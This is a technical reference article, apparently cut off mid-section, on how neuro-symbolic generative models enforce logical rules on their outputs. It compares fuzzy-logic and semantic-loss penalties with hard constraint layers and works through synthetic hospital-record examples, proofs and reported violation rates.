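# Do Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models Follow Rules Reliably?

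## Generative models, logical rules and the ways of joining them

A neuro-symbolic generative model uses a neural network to produce new data, text or designs, and applies logical rules to what it produces. The network learns from examples what outputs usually look like. The rules are conditions that each output either meets or breaks. Researchers have built such systems to generate medical and financial tables, molecules and sentences. These systems differ mainly in whether they apply the rules while training the network or while producing an output.

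### Sampling from a learned distribution

Training a generative model on real examples adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs follow a probability distribution close to the one behind the examples. The model then produces new examples by sampling from the distribution it has learned. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a common design for tables and images, a network called the generator turns a list of random numbers into a record. During training, a second network, the discriminator, scores records as real or generated, and each step adjusts the generator to produce records with a higher "real" score. Diffusion models and language models work differently inside, but they also generate outputs by sampling from a learned distribution.

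Suppose a hospital wants to share synthetic patient records instead of real ones. Each record holds the lowest and highest haemoglobin levels from a patient's stay, and the highest must be at least the lowest. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) use this example in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*. They trained five generators on six real tables, each with between 4 and 31 known rules. On WiDS, the medical table that contains the haemoglobin rule, 78.2% to 99.9% of the synthetic records broke at least one rule, depending on the generator. Those figures cover all of the table's rules, so the rate for the haemoglobin rule alone may be much lower, but a plot of records from one generator, TableGAN, shows frequent violations of it.

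A generator can fit the data closely and still make such errors. Suppose a patient's haemoglobin readings range from 11.8 to 12.1 grams per decilitre. A generator that comes within 0.3 of each number scores well on any measure that checks one column at a time, because haemoglobin varies between patients by several grams per decilitre. But an error of +0.3 in the minimum and −0.3 in the maximum gives a minimum of 12.1 and a maximum of 11.8, which is impossible. Such errors are harder to avoid when the gap between two columns is small relative to their values. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, tested an extreme case, a table of molecular energies in which one such gap is five orders of magnitude smaller than the energies. A generator without any rule mechanism put the energies in the right order 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

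A generator can score well on standard quality measures and still break logical rules. In *Synthesis Without Training*, Zhao, Raheem and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the vendor Betterdata AI, used a census table in which two columns record the same level of education, one as a diploma and the other as a number. Only 16 pairs of values are valid, but all three trained generators in their comparison produced invalid pairs. One of them, TabDiff, still scored 0.986 out of 1 for how well it matched single columns and 0.973 for how well it matched correlations between columns.

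Generators break some kinds of rule much more often than others. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, ran four current types of generator on seven public tables. Averaged over the generators, the share of records that broke at least one inequality ranged from zero to 77.8% across the tables, while the share that broke at least one equation was never below 98.2%. The hospital would have the same problem with equations if it added a third column for the difference between maximum and minimum, because a generator that produces the three numbers separately will almost never make them agree exactly.

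### Formulas, predicates and truth degrees

The simplest rules are propositional formulas, which combine true-or-false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". Let N stand for "the record contains a minimum" and M for "the record contains a maximum". The formula "if N then M, and if M then N" requires the record to contain both values or neither. Two statements allow four combinations of true and false, and two of the four satisfy this formula. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) uses formulas of this type. As is standard in logic, it calls a satisfying combination a "model" of the formula, a usage unrelated to generative models.

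Propositional logic cannot directly compare two numbers, so a designer uses a predicate, a function that takes a record and returns true or false. The haemoglobin predicate returns true when max − min ≥ 0. Quantifiers extend a predicate to a whole batch, requiring it to hold for every record ("for all") or for at least one ("there exists"). Rules may also contain an "or". For example, a hospital might accept records that either mark haemoglobin as not measured or contain a maximum no lower than the minimum. The acceptable records then fall into two separate regions. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, extended enforcement to rules of this kind.

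A true-or-false answer gives training little to work with. If a generator produces a maximum two grams too low, raising it by one gram leaves the answer at "false", so the training procedure receives no sign that the change helped. Fuzzy logic replaces the answer with a truth degree between 0 and 1. For an ordering rule, Upreti and Belle compute the degree as

σ((max − min)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

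and s is a width that the designer chooses. With s = 0.5, a maximum one gram above the minimum gets a degree of 0.88, and a maximum half a gram below it gets 0.27. A patient with a single blood test, whose maximum equals the minimum, gets 0.5, although the record meets the rule in full.

Fuzzy versions of the connectives then combine the degrees. *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network* (Upreti and Belle, 2026), which introduced the LTN-GAN, defines "and" as the product of two degrees, "not a" as 1 − a, and "if a then b" as the larger of 1 − a and b. Because "and" multiplies degrees, a record that scores 0.9 on each of ten rules scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, on their conjunction, even if it breaks none of them.

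### Penalising violations and ruling them out

Designs with soft constraints apply the rule during training. The LTN-GAN adds the term λ(1 − Sat) to the generator's loss, the quantity that training reduces. Sat is the truth degree of the rules over a batch of records, and λ is the logic weight, which sets how much the rules count relative to the other terms. A batch with many reversed haemoglobin values raises the loss, and training shifts the generator away from them. But the loss also includes the discriminator's score, so a generator can reach a low total while some records still break the rule. Semantic loss, which penalises the probability that a network assigns to rule-breaking outputs, has the same limitation. Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim only that their constrained GANs generate valid structures "with high probability".

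Designs with hard constraints act on the output. If the generator produces a minimum of 13.0 and a maximum of 11.5, a constraint layer can raise the maximum to 13.0. This is a final network layer that changes an output to meet the encoded rules. Alternatively, the network can produce a minimum and a gap, pass the gap through a function whose values are always positive, and add the result to the minimum, so that the maximum is always larger. A third design uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or shows that none exist, to assemble the final output. In *Neural Proposals, Symbolic Guarantees* (2026), a network proposes the building blocks of a graph, such as a molecule, and a solver joins them under the user's rules. When a language model writes the record as text, token masking can enforce the rules. Once the text contains a minimum of 13.0, the decoder assigns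 zero probability to every next token that would make a valid maximum impossible.

A record that meets the rule need not look like a real patient. In the example above, the constraint layer's correction leaves the minimum and maximum both at 13.0, as though the patient had had only one test. If the layer corrects most records this way, most of the hospital's table will look like this. Upreti and Belle saw the same effect in tests on three tables of chemical data, where every record was valid but nearly all lay exactly on the edge of the permitted region.

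### Four meanings of "reliable"

In the strictest sense, a system is reliable if every record it returns meets the encoded rule. Only an argument about the procedure that produces the records can establish this, because testing can only bound the violation rate. If 10,000 independent records contain no violations, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 invalid patient records per million.

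A weaker claim is that most records meet the rule. The satisfaction rate measures this by scoring each output as pass or fail and taking the share that pass. With several rules, the result depends on how failures are counted. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) distinguishes the share of records that break at least one rule from the average violation rate per rule. The two can differ widely. On a table of web-address data, Zhao, Guan and Liu found that 77.8% of records broke at least one inequality, while only 11.1% of all individual checks failed.

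Reliability can also mean that the system returns a record at all. The simplest hard method, rejection sampling, draws records until one passes the check. If a generator breaks at least one rule in 99.9% of its records, as two of the five did on WiDS, this takes about a thousand attempts per record. A program that never returned anything would trivially satisfy the strict guarantee, so yield, the share of attempts that return any output, needs to be measured separately. For text, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2025) prove in *TRIDENT* that their masked search returns a sequence that obeys the rule whenever one exists within the length limit.

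Finally, a rule may fail to express what its author wanted. For example, a record with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 400 passes the haemoglobin check, although no living patient has such values. Zhao, Guan and Liu used language models to propose rules, kept those violated by at most 0.5% of the applicable real records, and then repaired the synthetic tables until no measured violation remained. They state that agreement with the real table does not make a rule semantically correct or the list of rules complete.

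### Truth degrees and satisfaction rates

Papers on soft constraints often report an average truth degree as "satisfaction", which readers can easily mistake for the percentage of outputs that obey the rule. For example, a batch of a hundred patient records that each have a truth degree of 0.9 has the same average as a batch in which ninety records have a degree of 1 and ten have a degree of 0. Under the ordering predicate above, a record has a degree of at least 0.5 exactly when its maximum is no lower than its minimum. At that threshold, the first batch contains no violations, while 10% of the records in the second violate the rule.

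The choice of average can add to the confusion. For "for all" rules, the paper that introduced the LTN-GAN specifies a power mean of the truth degrees, typically with exponent 2, which means squaring the degrees, averaging them and taking the square root. The paper describes this as sensitive to low values, but squaring gives more weight to high ones, and the formula as printed ranks the batch with ten violations above the batch with none. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* instead describes an average over the errors, where each error is a record's shortfall from 1. With the same exponent, that version ranks the two batches correctly.

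| | All 100 records at 0.9 | 90 records at 1, 10 at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the degrees | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Power mean of the degrees, exponent 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 minus the power mean of the shortfalls, exponent 2 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Satisfaction rate at threshold 0.5 | 100% | 90% |

A reader cannot recover the satisfaction rate from any of the three averages. In one LTN-GAN experiment, the generator had to place points near the centres of a two-by-two grid. All 1,000 test points landed in the target areas, but the reported logic satisfaction was 0.823, a score that also includes rules about covering all four cells.

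### Guarantees and tuning

Researchers who favour hard constraints argue that logic provides a guarantee that neural training lacks. Stoian and colleagues write that loss-based methods do not guarantee that outputs satisfy the constraints, and *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) makes the same point about penalty methods for numerical constraints, both in training and in use. The measurements support this view. With a constraint layer, all five of Stoian and colleagues' generators had a violation rate of 0.0% on all six tables. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares a constraint layer with semantic loss on prediction tasks, where a network fills in answers rather than generating records. The layer satisfied the given formula by construction. With semantic loss, consistency with the rules rarely reached 1, and on sudoku it stayed between 0.23 and 0.42.

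The other position is that adherence depends on how people design the rules, weight them and match them to the data. Upreti and Belle reached this view from experiments with the LTN-GAN. They report that the best results need careful tuning of the constraints, the schedule for the logic weight and choices specific to each dataset, and that stronger enforcement often reduces the variety of the samples. A network may also not need to be given rules. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), a sequential model that received no constraints learned them from the data and achieved the best accuracy with almost no violations on tasks with true-or-false variables. The same study also supports the case for solvers, since exact repair by a solver did better than layers that correct outputs heuristically.

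These positions conflict less than they appear to. A violation rate near zero on one set of tasks is compatible with the claim that only a hard constraint excludes violations, and a proof of validity does not show that the records are realistic or the rules well chosen. The positions disagree mainly about how much the last few violations matter. If the hospital's software rejects a whole file because of one reversed pair, a violation rate of 0.1% is too high. The same rate may be harmless if the hospital only wants to train a classifier, and a repair that distorts the other records could then do more harm than good. Zhao, Guan and Liu measured this trade-off for their own repair method by training predictors on the synthetic tables before and after repair and testing them on real data. Average performance rose on four of the seven tables and fell by at most 0.042 on the other three.

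## The mathematics of putting rules into the training loss

To train a network on a rule, a designer has to turn the formula into a number that training can reduce. Logic Tensor Networks do this with degrees of truth, while semantic loss uses probability. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines semantic loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that an output sampled from the network's predictions satisfies the formula.

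### Semantic loss

Suppose the hospital's table has three yes-or-no columns for how a patient arrived: as an emergency, by appointment or by transfer. Exactly one of them must be "yes". For one record, the network gives the columns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program samples each column independently. Three outcomes satisfy the rule:

| Only "yes" | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
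| Emergency | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Appointment | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Transfer | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |

The sample therefore satisfies the rule with probability 0.582, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. The other 41.8% of samples break the rule: 21.6% have no "yes" at all and 20.2% have more than one. For a general formula, with p_i as the probability that statement i is true, the loss is

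−ln Σ (product of p_i over the true statements × product of (1 − p_i) over the false ones),

where the sum runs over every combination that satisfies the formula.

Training reduces the loss by raising the 0.7 and lowering the other two numbers. It would do the same even if the patient had come by appointment, because the formula does not depend on which column is correct. Xu and colleagues therefore add semantic loss, multiplied by the logic weight λ, to a loss that measures fit to the data.

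Semantic loss, unlike an average truth degree, converts directly into a violation rate. At a loss of L, a share 1 − e^(−L) of samples break the rule, so a loss of 0.01 corresponds to about 1%. The conversion holds only if the program samples outputs as the loss assumes, which here means sampling each column independently.

A satisfaction probability may also be high because the rule is easy to satisfy. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability with the share of all true-or-false combinations that satisfy the formula. For "exactly one of three", this share is 3/8, or 0.375, so the network's 0.582 is only a third of the way from chance to perfect satisfaction. The paper also shows that ordinary language-model training is a special case of semantic loss, in which the formula requires every token of the training text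 to be correct.

Xu and colleagues proved that semantic loss is the same for any two logically equivalent formulas. Fuzzy logic lacks this property. For example, if "emergency" has a truth degree of 0.7 and "and" multiplies truth degrees, the equivalent statement "emergency and emergency" has a degree of 0.49.

This exactness can require a lot of computation. Three columns have eight combinations, but a hundred have about 10³⁰. Computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary formula. In practice, a program first compiles the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that reuses shared calculations. It then computes the loss by multiplying probabilities at "and" gates and adding them at "or" gates. As Ahmed and colleagues explain, this takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, but in the worst case the circuit is exponentially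 larger than the formula.

### Constrained Adversarial Networks

Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks*, brought semantic loss into generative modelling. Their Constrained Adversarial Network (CAN) is a GAN whose generator minimises

GAN loss + λ × semantic loss.

Di Liello and colleagues began with a stricter penalty of zero for each valid output and infinity for each invalid one, averaged over everything the generator might produce. With that penalty, even a one-in-a-million chance of an invalid output makes the average infinite, so a generator that rarely breaks the rules is penalized as much as one that always does. They solved this by averaging the validity scores (1 for valid, 0 for invalid) before taking the logarithm. If v is the probability of an invalid output, the penalty becomes −ln(1 − v).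 This is 0.01 when v is 1%, 0.69 when v is 50% and 4.6 when v is 99%, and it is infinite only when v is 100%.

The finite penalty makes training possible, but removing the last 1% of violations lowers the penalty term by only about 0.01λ. These violations remain if removing them would raise the GAN loss by more than that.

Di Liello and colleagues show that a CAN produces no invalid outputs in the limit as λ goes to infinity, assuming that the generator can represent any distribution and that training reaches the best possible solution. This holds even if the training data contain invalid examples, which an ordinary GAN would reproduce. They describe the result as a sanity check, since real training often violates its assumptions, and advise users to validate every output before using it in safety-critical applications.

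The main experiment generated levels for the video game Super Mario Bros. A level is a grid of tiles, and its pipes consist of four tile types that must fit together. For example, a typical rule is that a pipe's top-left tile must have a left body tile below it. The share of valid levels rose from 47.6% with a plain GAN to 83.2% with the CAN, while training time rose from 72 to 122 minutes.

A large λ caused a different problem. The generator could reduce the penalty by leaving out pipes, since a level with no pipes breaks no rule about them. In other cases it placed pipes in the same positions every time. To avoid both outcomes, the researchers trained without the penalty for 5,000 passes through the data and then raised λ gradually to 0.2. They chose 0.2 because it was the highest value that kept at least 80% of the pipe tiles, not because it met a target for violations.

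Another rule required that a player be able to cross the level from left to right. Writing every possible path as a formula was impractical, so a second neural network estimated which tiles a player could reach, and the semantic loss used those estimates. A separate program that played the levels could finish 71.6% of the CAN's levels in one test and 62.3% in another, compared with 9.8% and 13.0% for the plain GAN. Searching the plain GAN's inputs for playable levels worked about as well, at 65.9% and 64.2%, but took around 22 minutes per level instead of 40 milliseconds.

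The designer of a CAN can also give users switches. Each switch is a yes-or-no input added to the generator, which is trained with the formula "the switch is on if and only if the output meets this rule". The user can then request or exclude a property without retraining the model. Di Liello and colleagues tested four switches for the types of atom in a molecule. Diversity rose from 91.0 to 98.8 on a 100-point scale, while the share of valid molecules fell from 97.4% to 96.6%. Training only penalises violations of the formula, so setting a switch makes the property more likely but does not guarantee it.

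### A toy model of the logic weight

A small model shows what λ can achieve when some of the training data break the rule. The derivation is this reference's own and does not come from the literature. Let d be the share of training records that break the rule and v the probability that the generator breaks it. Suppose training finds the v that minimises

−d ln v − (1 − d) ln(1 − v) − λ ln(1 − v).

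The first two terms are the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how well a model's probabilities fit the data. By themselves they are smallest when v = d, so the generator copies the data's violation rate. The third term is the semantic loss multiplied by λ. At the minimum the slope is zero:

−d/v + (1 − d + λ)/(1 − v) = 0, which gives v = d/(1 + λ).

If 5% of the hospital's records break the rule, the optimum depends on λ as follows:

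| Logic weight λ | Violation rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.5% |
| 49 | 0.1% |

The penalty has the same effect as adding λ valid records to the data for every real one. With λ = 9, a table of 100 records with 5 violations gains 900 valid records, which lowers the violation rate from 5% to 0.5%. No finite λ brings the rate to zero, because the invalid records stay in the data and the term −d ln v grows without bound as v approaches zero. Lowering the rate to one violation per million would require λ = 49,999.

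### Violations when the data are clean

If no training record breaks the rule, d is zero and the expression above becomes −(1 + λ) ln(1 − v). Its minimum is at v = 0 for every λ, including λ = 0. Ideal training on clean data would therefore remove all violations even without the penalty. Any violations that remain must come from a network with too little capacity, too little data, or training that stops short of the optimum.

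Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, derives a similar result for language models that write programs. At each step, some next tokens are allowed and others would make the program invalid. The usual training loss splits exactly into two parts. The first is −ln of the total probability on allowed tokens, which is a semantic loss for that step. The second measures how well the model chooses among the allowed tokens. For example, suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, another allowed token 0.3 and a forbidden token 0.4. The usual loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Of this, −ln 0.6 = 0.51 comes from the rule and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 from the choice among allowed tokens. Ordinary training therefore already gives the rule a weight of 1, and adding a penalty raises that weight to 1 + λ, as in the toy model.

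Kim's experiments also show that limited capacity leaves errors. In one, the model had to finish a line of code with a name from a permitted group of four, and it could find the right group only by evaluating an arithmetic formula. All the training examples were valid. With two layers, the model's loss was 1.1 above the theoretical minimum, and with eight layers it was still 0.53 above. The error grew with the length of the formula. Kim proves that a model with too few layers to work out which names are allowed cannot bring its loss close to the minimum, and increasing λ does not add layers.

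The networks in Ahmed and colleagues' prediction tasks also learned from valid answers only. One task was to find the shortest path through a small grid, with 1,600 examples in total. Another was to rank types of sushi by a person's preferences. Semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9% and the share of valid rankings from 2.7% to 69.8%. At the ideal optimum, 100% of answers in both tasks would be valid.

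Part of the shortfall may come from the way these networks represent their answers. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have come as an emergency or by appointment. The natural prediction is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but sampling each column independently with those probabilities satisfies "exactly one" only half the time. The loss reaches zero only if the network is certain of a single column. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that such losses bias networks with independent outputs towards overconfidence, and that the best solutions usually lie in separate regions, which makes them hard to find. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes the criticism, tracing it to a non-standard definition of semantic loss that leaves out negative examples.

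Ahmed and colleagues addressed this by adding a loss term that rewards certainty, but only among valid answers. The share of valid paths rose to 91.6% and the share of valid rankings to 96.0%. On a harder task, finding routes across maps from the game Warcraft II, the valid share rose only from 67.4% to 69.8%. A GAN has more freedom here than a predictor because it can output "emergency" with certainty for half of its random inputs and "appointment" for the other half, matching the data without breaking the rule.

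### What the toy model leaves out

The formula v = d/(1 + λ) assumes a cross-entropy loss, which GANs do not use. If we replace it with the loss of a GAN with an ideal discriminator, the optimal v for d = 5% is about 1.1% at λ = 1 and three per million at λ = 9. These figures are also this reference's own calculation. The optimal v is still above zero for every finite λ, but it falls much faster as λ grows than it does with cross-entropy, so the percentages in the table do not apply to a CAN.

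The model also does not account for which valid outputs the generator produces. A Mario generator that leaves out every pipe has v = 0 and looks perfect by this measure. The model further assumes that training can set v freely. In a real network, the same parameters control rule-following and everything else, so a larger λ can reduce violations but also lower fidelity.

For these reasons a designer cannot simply choose a violation rate and solve for λ. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes this one of its main objections to fixed penalties, since λ sets how much the rule counts relative to the task, not the level of compliance. In one of the paper's examples, a network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, and finding a suitable λ took seven full training runs. In a simple mathematical example, no λ works, because every value below 1 gives a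 solution that violates the requirement as badly as possible, and every value above 1 gives one that overshoots it and does much worse on the task.

They recommend setting a target level and letting training adjust the weight λ. Training raises λ while the model breaks the requirement and lowers λ when the model more than meets it. In the toy model, a target of 0.1% would bring λ to 49 without anyone having to know d. Ramirez and colleagues tested the method on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The method reached the target across a wide range of settings, while none of the fixed weights they tried did. The rule is still a soft constraint, and they acknowledge that a model can meet a requirement on its training data and miss it on new data.

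### Pseudo-semantic loss for sequences

Semantic loss, as Xu and colleagues defined it, requires independent outputs. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time and each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Computing the probability that the tenth token is "yes" therefore requires a sum over every possible sequence of nine earlier tokens, or about 2 × 10⁴² sequences for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A circuit does not help because it saves time by reusing partial results, which here change with the preceding text. In general, the calculation is #P-hard even for a rule about a single token.

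Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, replaced the exact probability with an estimate around a sample. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. The model generates one sequence.
2. The program creates every variant that differs from it in one position, and the model computes the probability of each variant.
3. For each position, the program rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result shows how likely each token is at that position if all the others stay fixed.
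4. The program treats the positions as independent, and a circuit computes the probability that the rule holds. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

For a sudoku grid with 81 cells and nine digits, the second step covers 729 combinations of cell and digit, which is manageable.

The estimate can be far from the true probability of satisfying a rule. Suppose a language model fills in only the "emergency" and "appointment" columns, and exactly one must be "yes". It gives a probability of 0.45 to each of the two valid answers and 0.05 to each of the two invalid ones, so it satisfies the rule 90% of the time. If the sample is "yes, no", each column keeps its sampled value with probability 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, when the other is fixed. Treating the columns as independent then gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An invalid sample gives 0.18. The average over all samples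 is 0.756, well below the true 0.9. A designer can use the estimate to steer training, but has to measure the satisfaction rate separately.

The 2023 experiments used small networks and are now mainly of historical interest. The share of valid solutions to sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells rose from 22.4% to 28.2%, and the share of valid routes on the Warcraft maps rose from 76.6% to 79.0%, so most of the violations remained in both tests.

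The third test used the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The rule banned words on a list of slurs and swear words. For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 continuations and used an automatic classifier to check whether at least one was toxic. This happened for 34.1% of prompts with the original model and for 14.1% after further training on the model's own non-toxic text. Adding pseudo-semantic loss to that training lowered the figure to 9.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 25.9 for the original model to 28.7 with the further training alone and 28.1 with the added loss.

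These figures measure toxicity, not how often a listed word appeared, so they don't show how often the model followed the rule. Text can be toxic without containing any word on the list. When Ahmed and colleagues blocked the listed words outright in the original GPT-2, 27.9% of prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation.

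## Proofs that a rule holds by construction, and what they assume

A constraint layer corrects the network's output using fixed arithmetic with no learned parameters, so one can prove that the corrected output always satisfies the rules. Stoian and colleagues proved this for tables of numbers in 2024.

### How the constraint layer works

The designer writes each rule as a linear inequality, in which a sum of columns, each multiplied by a fixed number, must be at least zero or strictly greater than zero. The haemoglobin rule becomes max − min ≥ 0. The designer also chooses an order for the columns, and the layer sets their values one at a time in that order.

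Choosing values one column at a time can leave a later column with no valid value. In the paper's example, two columns must satisfy x1 ≥ x2 and x2 > 5. No rule limits x1 by itself, so a naive procedure would accept x1 = 3. No value of x2 would then work, because it would have to be both at most 3 and greater than 5.

A preparation step that runs once before training prevents this. The program starts with the last column in the order and eliminates it from the rules. Each rule that contains the column gives it either a lower bound or an upper bound. For every pair of a lower and an upper bound, the program adds a rule that the lower bound must not exceed the upper bound. It sets aside the rules that contained the column and moves on to the previous column. In the example, x2 has the lower bound 5 and the upper bound x1, so the new rule is x1 > 5.

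When the generator produces a record, the layer handles each column in three steps:

1. It inserts the values it has already settled into the rules for this column, which turns them into numerical bounds.
2. It finds the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.
3. It keeps the value if it lies between the two, and otherwise moves it to the bound it has crossed.

A strict rule such as x2 > 5 has no smallest permitted value, so the layer adds a small margin to the bound. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the generator produces (3, 3). The first value must exceed 5, so it becomes 5.1. The second must exceed 5 and be at most 5.1, so it also becomes 5.1. The sample (7, 3) becomes (7, 5.1), because its first value was already valid.

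The order in which the layer settles the columns determines which one changes. If a record has a minimum of 13.0 and a maximum of 11.5, the layer raises the maximum if it settles the minimum first; otherwise it lowers the minimum to 11.5. Both results are valid. A record that already meets every rule passes through unchanged in any order. Stoian and colleagues suggest starting with the columns that the generator reproduces most accurately, so that the layer uses reliable values to correct less reliable ones.

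The preparation step can produce exponentially many rules when the original rules share many columns, but this did not happen in the paper's tests. In 29 of 30 combinations of generator and table, the layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time needed to generate 1,000 records.

### Why the theorem holds for any network

By the theorem, every record leaving the layer satisfies all the rules, provided they are a finite set of linear inequalities that at least one record can satisfy. This holds for any generator and any column order.

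The proof goes through the columns in order. The first column has only fixed numbers as bounds, and these are compatible because some record satisfies all the rules. For the next column, suppose the values set so far satisfy every rule that involves only their columns, including the rules added during preparation. The added rules ensure that no lower bound on the next column exceeds an upper bound, so at least one permitted value exists, and the layer sets the column to one. The same argument applies to each later column until the record is complete.

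In this argument, the network's output is only the starting point for the correction, so an untrained network with random weights would also yield valid records. The guarantee needs no logic weight, and it holds even if the training data contain violations.

It does rest on five premises:

1. At least one record satisfies all the rules together. If one rule requires a maximum above 20 and another a maximum below 18, no valid output exists.
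2. The rules are finite in number, and each is a linear inequality over the continuous columns of a single record. An equation counts as two inequalities, so the layer can enforce "difference = maximum − minimum". It cannot enforce the formula for body mass index, which divides weight by the square of height. Nor can it ensure that no two records share a patient number, because that rule compares records.
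3. The designer has encoded the rules correctly. If someone swaps the two haemoglobin columns in the formula, every record will have a maximum no higher than its minimum.
4. The computer's arithmetic matches the arithmetic in the proof.
5. Nothing changes the record after the layer.

Guarantees for other designs need similar premises, although the kinds of rule they allow differ.

### Rounding and later processing

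The proof uses real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. This matters most for strict rules, such as x2 > 5. In their code, Stoian and colleagues set the margin to the smallest positive number the computer can represent. In the common 32-bit format, that number is below 10⁻³⁷, while the next number the computer can store after 5 is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ higher. With ordinary addition, 5 plus the margin is therefore exactly 5, which breaks the rule. The problem did not show up in the paper's tests, which measured a violation rate of zero. In their later paper, Stoian and Giunchiglia instead tie the margin to the precision of the number format.

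Rules with "at least" avoid this problem, but a long sum can still miss its bound by a rounding error, and one rule in the paper's table of web addresses involves 17 columns. A network whose training has failed may also output NaN ("not a number"), which clipping may leave in place.

Processing after the layer can do more damage. Suppose the hospital exports the minimum to one decimal place but rounds the maximum to a whole number. A valid record with a minimum of 12.3 and a maximum of 12.4 then has a maximum of 12, which is below its minimum. Rounding every column the same way can still break a rule. The percentages 33.6, 33.6 and 32.8 add up to 100, but rounded to whole numbers they add up to 101. Adding noise for privacy or filling in missing values can also break rules.

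Generators often work with rescaled numbers, so the layer has to act after the program converts them back to the original units, which is where Stoian and colleagues place it. The hospital should still check the finished file, because the theorem covers only the layer's output.

### Rules that contain "or"

When linear inequalities are joined by "and", the record halfway between any two valid records is also valid. Many rules lack this property, such as a rule for a table of house sales that a house in postcode 98004 or 98005 must cost more than $400,000. In 2025, Stoian and Giunchiglia introduced the Disjunctive Refinement Layer for such rules. It accepts any combination of linear inequalities built with "and", "or" and "not".

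One of their examples has five columns. The fifth value must lie between the first and the fourth, and if it exceeds the second, it must be at least the third. If the first four values are 2, 4, 7 and 9, the fifth can lie anywhere from 2 to 4 or from 7 to 9. The layer moves an invalid value to the nearest permitted one, so 5 becomes 4 and 6 becomes 7.

The preparation step again has to ensure that a permitted value exists. Here it derives two rules for the first four columns:

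- x1 ≤ x4
- x1 ≤ x2 or x3 ≤ x4

Without the second rule, the whole range from x1 to x4 could fall inside the forbidden gap between x2 and x3. Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the resulting records always satisfy the rules, under the same premises as before. Their preparation step also detects rules that contradict each other, so the designer does not have to check the first premise separately. The number of derived rules can still grow very quickly. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* points out that a different column order also produces a different layer.

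They tested the new layer with five generators on five tables. Without any layer, every generator broke at least one rule in every record of the house-sales table. The 2024 layer could enforce only the linear rules. With it, at least half of the records were still invalid in 5 of the 25 combinations of generator and table, and one generator's house-sales records were all invalid. These violations fell outside the 2024 layer's guarantee, which did not cover rules with "or". With the new layer, no records were invalid in any of the 25 combinations.

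The tests also compared the new layer with rejection sampling. On the house-sales table, rejection sampling produced no usable sample in 24 hours. On the other four tables, it took 0.37 to 1.54 seconds to produce 1,000 records, while the layer took 0.10 to 0.22 seconds.

### A separate output for each alternative

*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) had already handled "or" in another way. It rewrites the rules as a list of alternatives, each containing only conditions joined by "and", and then gives the network a separate output formula for each alternative.

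Suppose a value must be at least 2 or at most −2. Let g(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a function that is always positive. The two output formulas are

g(x) + 2 and −g(−x) − 2.

If the network produces x = 1, the first formula gives 3.31 and the second gives −2.31. Both results are valid, so the guarantee holds whichever one the model selects. Training adjusts the selection to fit the data. In exact arithmetic the results never lie on the boundary, so this method avoids the exact ties that clipping creates.

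Hoernle and colleagues acknowledge that the list of alternatives can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For example, twenty rules with two options each can expand into 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million output formulas.

### Removing invalid outputs from the distribution

Yes-or-no columns allow a more direct approach. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, set the probability of every invalid output to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1. In their notation, the probability of an output y for an input x is

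p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x),

where q is the probability before the correction and c is 1 if the output satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of q × c over all possible outputs.

The hospital's three arrival columns show the effect. Before the correction, the network satisfied "exactly one" with a total probability of 0.582. The layer divides the probability of each valid outcome by that total:

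| Only "yes" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0.504 | 0.866 |
| Appointment | 0.054 | 0.093 |
| Transfer | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Any invalid combination | 0.418 | 0 |

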